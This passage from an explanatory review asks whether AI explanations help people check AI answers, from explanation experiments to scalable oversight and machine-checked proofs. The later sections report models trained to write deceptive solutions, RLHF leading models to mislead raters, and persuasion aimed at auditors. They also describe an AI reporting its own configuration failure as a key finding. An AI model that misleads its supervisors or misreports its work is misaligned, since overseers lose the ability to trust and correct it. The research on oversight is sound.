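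Suppose there are 100 requirements and the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule. If a faulty schedule breaks 25 requirements, it passes each random check with probability 0.75, so 11 checks are enough. If it breaks only one, the organiser needs 299 random checks, and checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. Spot checks therefore suit answers in which a single mistake shows up in many places.

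More checks also give people more chances to reject a correct answer by mistake. If the organiser carries out each of 11 checks properly 98% of the time, they could reject up to 20% of good schedules. These results are mathematical, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc did not test them on people.

### The evidence from 29 results

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. For each, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether people and the AI reached complementary performance. In five results, both happened. In 21, neither did. In the other three, the explanation didn't enable verification and the team did better than either partner alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence. Two of these doubtful results come from Bansal and colleagues, and the third comes from the experiment on matched image patches.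 Here are the same results, grouped by the kind of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Complementary performance | Doubtful | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Written justification or quoted evidence | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Path through a maze | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every explanation that enabled verification succeeded, and no other explanation clearly did. But the table would look almost the same if feature attributions simply didn't work, because they make up 20 of the 24 results for explanations that didn't enable verification. The written explanations are a better test, but there are only seven of them.

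For those seven, a lot depends on how Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification. They don't describe a procedure, such as asking people who didn't know the results to rate the explanations. Two of the seven concern multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld marked the explanations as unverifiable in the unsuccessful experiment (Parrish et al., 2022) and as verifiable in the successful one (Bowman et al., 2022). People in the second experiment could interact with the AI, which may well make checking easier, but someone who already knew the results could probably have found a reason for either label.

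Complementary performance is also an indirect measure of verification. The table counts the question-answering experiment by González and colleagues as a success, but all its participants judged the system's answers. None answered the questions alone, so there was no unaided score to compare with the team's.

An example from the same paper shows how far apart error detection and team performance can be. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly whether it is right. They accept its right answers and do the other images themselves, so their expected accuracies are

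Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Avery and Blake both catch every error, yet their scores are 27 points apart. Perfect verification adds only two points to Avery's score and five to Blake's, because the AI is rarely right. It would rarely save them time either, since by the rule from the section on checking costs, each check would have to take less than a tenth as long as the task. Fok and Weld conclude that overall performance is a better goal than making people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But if the aim is to catch the AI's errors, Avery and Blake do equally well.

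A fairer test of the thesis would measure verifiability first and team performance afterwards. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that might make this possible. Raters, usually other language models, judge whether an AI's answer is right, with and without its written justification. Cases fall into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether raters judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged equally across the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50%.

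Researchers could score explanations in this way and then test whether the scores predict how many errors people catch. But there is little evidence that language models can stand in for people. Zhu and colleagues compared language models with 19 undergraduates on maths problems. The justifications raised the accuracy of models that answered without reasoning first from 55.0% to 84.8%, but the students' accuracy fell slightly, from 83.6% to 80.9%.

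### What an attribution leaves out

An attribution shows which parts of the input influenced the model, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer is correct. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations computed from the model alone can't help people judge whether an answer is correct unless those people bring some knowledge of the task.

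The software computes the attribution from the input and the model without using the true label, so someone who has already seen the prediction learns nothing more from the attribution about whether the prediction is right. The proof assumes that the prediction is the best answer the model can give.

Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort articles by topic but understands no human language. If the software highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the article is about sport. Human readers can also assess whether a highlighted feature is relevant and whether it should affect the answer as it did. A judge may know, for example, that race shouldn't affect a prediction about reoffending.

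In practice, this knowledge seldom exposes errors, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and also reach right answers for bad ones. Suppose an AI is right 80 times out of 100, and its highlights look clearly unreasonable for six of the 20 wrong predictions and eight of the 80 right ones. Unreasonable highlights are three times as common among the wrong predictions, but someone who rejected all 14 predictions that had them would reject more right answers than wrong ones and still miss the other 14 errors. As Fok and Weld point out, even a person who realises that an answer may be right despite a bad reason has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

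For some wrong predictions, no explanation could help people detect the error. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower later repays and the other defaults. Nothing in the applications could lead a loan officer to approve one and refuse the other.

### Accurate explanations that don't help with checking

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can verify the answer. If someone guesses the solution to a puzzle and then works out a proof, the proof doesn't describe how they found the solution, but others can use it to check the solution. A list of every weight in a large linear model is completely faithful but of no practical use for checking an answer.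 The part-based bird classifier IsoPartFormer had a similar problem. Its explanations were unusually faithful, but people who used them did little better than chance at judging whether its predictions were correct.

Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict what a model will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 people with a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. Each line contained either a peak or a valley in one short stretch, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the heatmap covered the stretch with the peak or valley, and for the others the researchers shifted it partly off that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

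| Overlap between the heatmap and the right stretch | AI's answer predicted correctly | Participants who could describe the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With heatmaps of 70% overlap or less, participants did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heatmaps.

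This experiment doesn't show whether faithful explanations help people catch errors, because the simulated AI never made any. A heatmap that accurately showed what the AI relied on therefore also showed what mattered for the task. With a real model, as Baer and colleagues note, an explanation can accurately describe a pattern that the model should not have relied on. A person then has to recognise that the model shouldn't have used the pattern, which requires knowledge that the heatmap doesn't supply.

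### Cases that fit the thesis badly

Fok and Weld say that nearest neighbours don't enable verification, but some ways of choosing similar images have helped people catch more errors. In Ford and Keane's experiment, for example, people rated wrong labels lower when they saw typical examples than when they saw the closest ones. The thesis can accommodate this finding, because verifiability is a matter of degree and a labelled photograph at least shows what the predicted class looks like. But if people can call any successful design partly verifiable after seeing the results, no evidence can count against the thesis.

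Deriving a prediction in advance is safer. If the thesis is right, similar images should help only when the wrong class looks different from the right one. Results from Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen fit this prediction reasonably well. Similar images made people worse at catching errors on dog breeds, many of which look nearly identical, but not on everyday objects.

The benefit of selective explanations is harder to account for. Greying out some of the highlighted words gave readers no new way to check a film review and didn't make them measurably faster, yet they accepted fewer wrong predictions. This doesn't contradict the proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues, because people, not the model, judged which words were relevant. Perhaps ordinary highlights distract readers from a check they could do well alone, and greying some out reduces the distraction. But the gain appeared in only one comparison,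 so it is weak evidence against the thesis.

Two-sided arguments rarely establish which side is right, so the thesis implies that they should do little to help people detect errors. The results roughly fit this, since none of the three experiments clearly showed that people caught more errors with arguments for both sides than with no arguments. Two-sided arguments had a larger advantage over one-sided explanations, probably because one-sided explanations can persuade people to accept a wrong verdict.

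Coloured highlights that link a model's reasoning to facts in the question are a more serious problem for the thesis that explanations help when they make answers easier to verify. The highlights do make part of the answer easier to verify, but students who saw them missed more errors. To help people find a mistake, an explanation has to make the mistaken part easier to check. If only some other part is easy to check, the whole answer can look verified.

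How much an explanation helps also depends on what people can check without it. In the Google DeepMind study, where people could already search the web themselves, quotations from sources did not clearly help them catch more of the AI's errors than they caught without them, even though quotations are among the most verifiable explanations available.

### Other accounts of why some designs work

Showing people alternatives to the model's prediction seems to help most when the question is a comparison, as in the maze with three exits. This is what we would expect from the verification thesis. Alternatives also helped in other tasks. People rejected more wrong labels when they saw photographs of five likely species than when they saw five photographs of the predicted one, and showing the evidence for every possible house price reduced overreliance. But alternatives aren't always necessary, since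 people also caught more errors when they saw a single maze path or a single quoted sentence. And in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting the evidence for both sentiments brought no significant gain.

Another possibility is that good explanations contain new information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* defines the value of a signal as how much it raises the expected score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome and always makes the best choice.

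If an AI is right 80% of the time and there is no other signal, the ideal decision-maker accepts every answer and scores 80%. Suppose the system also quotes passages, which support 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Accepting the supported answers and rejecting the rest then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88%, eight points higher. The unreasonable highlights in the earlier example do not improve overall accuracy. Of the 14 predictions with such highlights, eight are right and six are wrong, so the best choice is still to accept them all. Rejecting them would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did over a third more harm than rejecting a right one.

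Experiments by Zhu and colleagues support the idea that new information matters. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in more formal prose or in simpler language had small, inconsistent effects on the team's verifiability score, and all three styles lowered it on grade-school maths. Making a model's less confident answers sound hesitant typically raised the score by less than two points. Comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem, and adding any disagreements to the justification, raised it by 2.4 to 8.3 points on two sets of maths problems. For factual questions, adding a stronger model's fact-checks raised it by 2.6 to 8.6 points, although marking a claim as false nearly gives the rater the answer.

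Explanations can also help without adding new information. An ideal decision-maker could work out the path through a maze or the solution to a maths problem unaided, but real people have limited time and make mistakes, so being shown the path or the worked solution helps them. Layout can matter for the same reason. Students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues found more faulty steps when they saw a solution as a graph, whereas the raters who gained little from restyled justifications were language models. The verification thesis covers explanations that add information and those that don't, because a person may lack either the evidence or the time to check an answer.

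Some designs may only make people warier, as adding boxes to similar photographs of birds seems to have done. But wariness can't explain the results of González and colleagues, whose participants accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw a sentence of evidence.

Chen, Feng and colleagues emphasize what people already know. To test this account, they asked 242 people whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a simulated AI's prediction, and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more. The researchers showed some participants "A" and "B" instead of the feature names, which kept them from using general knowledge about incomes. These participants agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. Half of the predictions contradicted common sense, such as a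 low income for someone with a master's degree, and only participants who saw the real names had a reason to disagree.

The highlight mattered much less than whether the prediction fit people's beliefs. Among the 70 people who believed that education affects income more than age does and that both raise it, agreement with predictions that fit those beliefs was 91% when the highlight was on education and 84% when it was on age. They agreed with predictions that contradicted their beliefs only 22% to 25% of the time. The experiment measured agreement and had no correct answers to check predictions against, so it can't show whether people's knowledge helped them catch real errors. The results suggest that people relied mostly on their own view of the case and used the highlight as a minor clue.

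This account adds a condition to the verification thesis more than it competes with it. Fok and Weld accept that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. They point to psychological research by Laughlin and Ellis, who found in 1986 that a group solving maths problems needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that person could demonstrate it to the others. Demonstrating it required, among other things, that the others knew enough to recognise a correct solution. Almost any reader can check Einstein's birthplace against an encyclopedia entry, but a reader needs to know where the prostate is and what a tumour looks like to begin checking a prediction with a heatmap on a prostate scan.

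## Whether the gains carry over to supervising more capable AI

To supervise an AI system, people have to know enough to recognise a correct answer, but AI systems increasingly do work that their supervisors couldn't do themselves. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such systems scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. The difficulty starts during training, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer a wrong answer because it looks right, the model learns to give more answers like it.

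If checking still takes little effort as other tasks get harder, as it did when the mazes grew larger, people could supervise an AI that is far better at those tasks than they are.

For the gains to carry over, a checkable explanation has to exist, and the person has to be able to tell that it addresses the real question, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem is useless. Training also must not have taught the model to make its errors look convincing. The maze experiments met all these conditions by design.

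### Two tests on harder tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, fact-finding, reasoning, reading and deception detection. On the deception questions, people read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and said whether it was behaving suspiciously.

Excluding one test on which it was almost perfect, the language model GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly. A majority vote of people working without AI help got 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between people and the AI got 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

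Its confidence was least useful for detecting deception. In a sample from all the tests, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On the deception questions, this happened about half the time, which is no better than chance. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study contributed most by reviewing the AI's least confident answers, and that approach can't work where confidence doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

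Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on 191 questions where the AI had low confidence. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which was not a significant gain, on those it got wrong. About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from questions the AI had already answered correctly. People also tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was right.

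In the other kind of help, the AI split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones. It answered those it was confident about and left the rest, about a fifth, to people. This seemed to help with fact-finding and with questions about long texts, but it made no clear difference to deception detection. The low-confidence set contained only about 30 deception questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But the subtasks could also leave out the real question. When a transcript showed an assistant giving gardening advice, for example, the AI wrote subtasks about the advice and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so someone could answer them all correctly and learn nothing about deception.

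Shi and colleagues tested similar help on 3,957 questions, most of them closer to real safety work, such as recognising an AI's lies or judging whether a robot's plan is dangerous. Some of their 416 participants saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. Others worked through subtasks written by Google's Gemini.

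As described in the section on testing, the subtasks made people much worse on questions that the AI had answered wrongly. The candidate answers had a similar effect. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, a three-person vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidate answers. Overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%.

| Kind of help | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Change in accuracy where the AI was wrong |
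|---|---|---|
| Two likeliest answers, low-confidence questions only (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

For every 100 questions, the subtasks led people to answer about seven more correctly where Gemini was right and about five fewer where it was wrong. The two studies may have found different effects on the AI's errors because they used different questions. Xu and colleagues gave help only on questions where the AI was unsure and people were seldom right anyway, so the help could not lower people's accuracy much. Shi and colleagues also included questions that the AI confidently got wrong.

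Seeing alternatives did little to protect people from the AI's first choice. On the lie-detection test, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's first choice, so perhaps its rationale for that answer was more persuasive. The subtasks often left people with little to do. On one test, Gemini had filled in 96% of them, leaving no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

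Both kinds of help also made people less likely to recognise unsafe plans. In one set, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so they seem to have become more willing to approve any plan, which is the wrong direction for a safety check.

These comparisons are observational, because the researchers in both studies recruited people separately for each condition. In the larger study, the assistants couldn't search the web, but the models that supplied the benchmark answers could on two of the tests. On one of those two tests, people's accuracy was 26 points lower with candidate answers, which may be due more to a poor assistant than to the format.

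A candidate answer or a filled-in subtask gives people a conclusion to accept, but no passage or test result that would expose a mistake, so neither method made the AI's work easy to check. The DeepMind study had found that showing evidence without a verdict avoided much of this harm. The two newer studies give good reasons not to show supervisors the AI's answers, but they don't show how well people would do with evidence they could check.

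### What became of earlier methods

The first experiments were more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable chatbot while they answered exam questions and questions about stories they had too little time to read. People with the chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot or people alone. Models have since improved a great deal, and it is harder to help people beat a model that starts far ahead of them. On hard questions that Xu and colleagues took from the same collection of stories, GPT-5-mini alone answered 80.6% correctly, compared with 61.1% for a vote of unaided people.

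Another approach is to train a model as a critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code. It found more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both describe this result as mixed, because the critic did better than people working alone but the team did not surpass the critic.

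Critiques are worth testing further because a good one is easy to check. If a critic writes that a program fails on an empty list, the reviewer can run it on one. But a correct critique establishes only that one fault exists, and when the critic finds nothing, the reviewer must again trust an AI's verdict.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and a larger model to write correct solutions that the small one would accept. They also trained the larger model to write wrong solutions that would fool the small one, which gave the small model harder examples to learn from. As training went on, people checking solutions under time limits became better at judging the honest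 ones and worse at judging the deceptive ones. Training only for correct answers, by contrast, made solutions harder to follow.

Their method relies on a small model in place of a human reader. This is risky because language models were a poor guide to students' judgement in the later experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

The deceptive solutions show that training can teach a model to hide mistakes if someone sets out to do so. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect that was unintended. Wen and colleagues trained models in the usual way, by rewarding answers that people would probably approve of, and then gave people a few minutes to judge answers about long texts and short computer programs. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers about texts and 18 points more of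 the wrong programs than before the training.

The rejection rate on wrong predictions can also drop without people getting worse at catching any given kind of error. In the invented example below, people catch 90% of a model's plain errors and 30% of its convincing ones, and the model answers 100 questions.

| | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
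| Before training | 16 | 4 | 78% | 4.4 |
| Training removes most plain errors | 2 | 4 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Training also doubles the convincing errors | 2 | 8 | 42% | 5.8 |

In the second row, people catch a smaller share of the errors only because the easy ones are gone, and they accept fewer errors than before. In the third row, the model makes half as many errors as it did before training, but people accept more errors than before. Someone who tracks only the model's accuracy would think supervision had become safer. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to count accepted errors before and after training, using questions with known answers.

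Shi and colleagues point out that if AI help leads raters to repeat the model's mistakes, their ratings may reward those mistakes in the next round of training and create a feedback loop.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is the best example of a field where work can be easy to check. In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by explicit rules, so a computer can check the proof, and neither fatigue nor persuasive prose affects the result. Mathematicians mostly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

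Until recently, few people could put in the work needed to produce a formal proof. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI released a proof, with a formal version, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

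Reading the Fermat proof at one line a second, without stopping, would take five months. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to read it to know that the theorem follows. A person only has to check the statement of the theorem, which is a line or two long, and a longer proof doesn't add to that work.

People still have to check whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

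That slip would be noticed, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. An error that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote that *n* must be at least 3 and also less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof that is valid but has nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

A formal proof can also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker would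 think that Lean had confirmed the whole paper.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This fits the idea that formal checking prevents such errors, but it is weak evidence, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

Reading a formal theorem's statement can be a large job when it depends on definitions that experts haven't yet checked. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional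 cases on the list.

According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof does help rule out a definition that describes the wrong group, because the right group would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem weaker, and the weaker theorem could still be proved.

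The check can also require a powerful computer, and it depends on some trust in software. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's core checker also had a soundness bug in 2026, the kind of bug that could let it accept an invalid proof.

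Mathematicians disagree about what a passed check is worth to them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean and explains how others can do the same. By contrast, the Proofs and Prompts author writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

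The optimistic view is stronger on catching errors, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and inspect the statement. The sceptical author is right that the check doesn't help anyone understand the proof, but a supervisor who only has to accept or reject a result doesn't need to understand it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) shares the enthusiasm for large-scale formal proof but warns that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. The unchecked definitions are one possible source of such damage, because later proofs would build on any mistakes in them.

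### Work without a certificate

Most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

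A mistake from the previous round shows why such work is hard to check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra designed and ran on language models. Astra set the models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Quoted evidence would not have exposed this error, because a reader who compared the figure with the records would have found that 22% of the runs had failed. Catching the mistake required asking why they failed, which takes experience with such experiments. Hong and colleagues note that someone still has to find and fix every mistake in work like this. That person may have to reconstruct much of the work, so checking can take almost as long as doing it.

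Their results also include a task that was easy to check, basic chart-making. They removed it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People who know the data can often see at a glance whether a simple chart is acceptable.

Using another AI to check the work doesn't yet solve the problem for open-ended tasks. In the November round, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A supervisor who asked the same model for a second opinion could therefore get a confident endorsement of the weaker version.

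When people can't check an answer, they may have to go by how convincing it sounds, and AI is now very good at sounding convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

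The AI's advantage came largely from writing more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When a second experiment limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Knowing more about the issue helped people resist only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

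These experiments measured opinions on questions without a single right answer, so they don't show how often people would accept a false claim. The AI also had instructions to persuade, which an AI reporting on its own work normally wouldn't. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, could use persuasion on its auditors. An auditor who receives 294 words at once has more claims to check than one who receives 54.

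This suggests that limiting how much an AI can write in defence of its work would be a simple precaution. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which one matters more. A limit would do harm if it removed evidence the auditor needs, so it should apply only to the AI's argument, not to quotations or test results.

### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists can point out that the range of checkable work can grow. Until this year, a formal proof of a major theorem could take a team years, and now an AI can write one in days. AI could also write tests for a program or list every source behind a claim. A more capable AI would then be easier to supervise, because it would be better at producing work that people and simple software can check. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that overseeing AI beyond human ability may require the AI to generate evidence, tests or subtasks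 that people can verify.

They can also argue that people still notice things that models miss. On 12.7% of the questions in the same study, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. People's errors also correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so a person was a more independent check than a second model. Similarly, in one of Xu and colleagues' deception tests, people noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links.

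Sceptics can reply that nobody has found a reliable way to use those differences. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tests, confidence scores and kinds of help for deciding whose answer to use. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The possible gain also shrinks as models improve, because people can correct an AI only where it is wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, they can add at most one point of accuracy, although the remaining 1% of cases could still include the most important one.

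The sceptics' stronger argument is that nobody can yet formally state what supervisors most need to know. A mathematician can write down the theorem to be proved, but there is not yet a formal statement that means "this assistant is not deceiving its user" or "this research plan is sound", so a checker has nothing to prove. Easier questions can then replace the real one, as the gardening subtasks did. Training adds to the danger because a model rewarded for passing a check will learn to pass it, and it will learn to do so through honest work only if the check is hard to pass any other way.

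Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. The optimists have the better evidence for mathematics and for software with a precise specification, where people's main task is to read the specification carefully. The evidence favours the sceptics for research judgement and for detecting deception, although most of it comes from studies of help that gave people conclusions rather than checks. A fairer test would randomly assign people to receive nothing, the AI's answers, or only evidence and test results. It should include the AI's high-confidence mistakes, as Shi and colleagues recommend, because people would never see these in a system that sends them only the uncertain cases.
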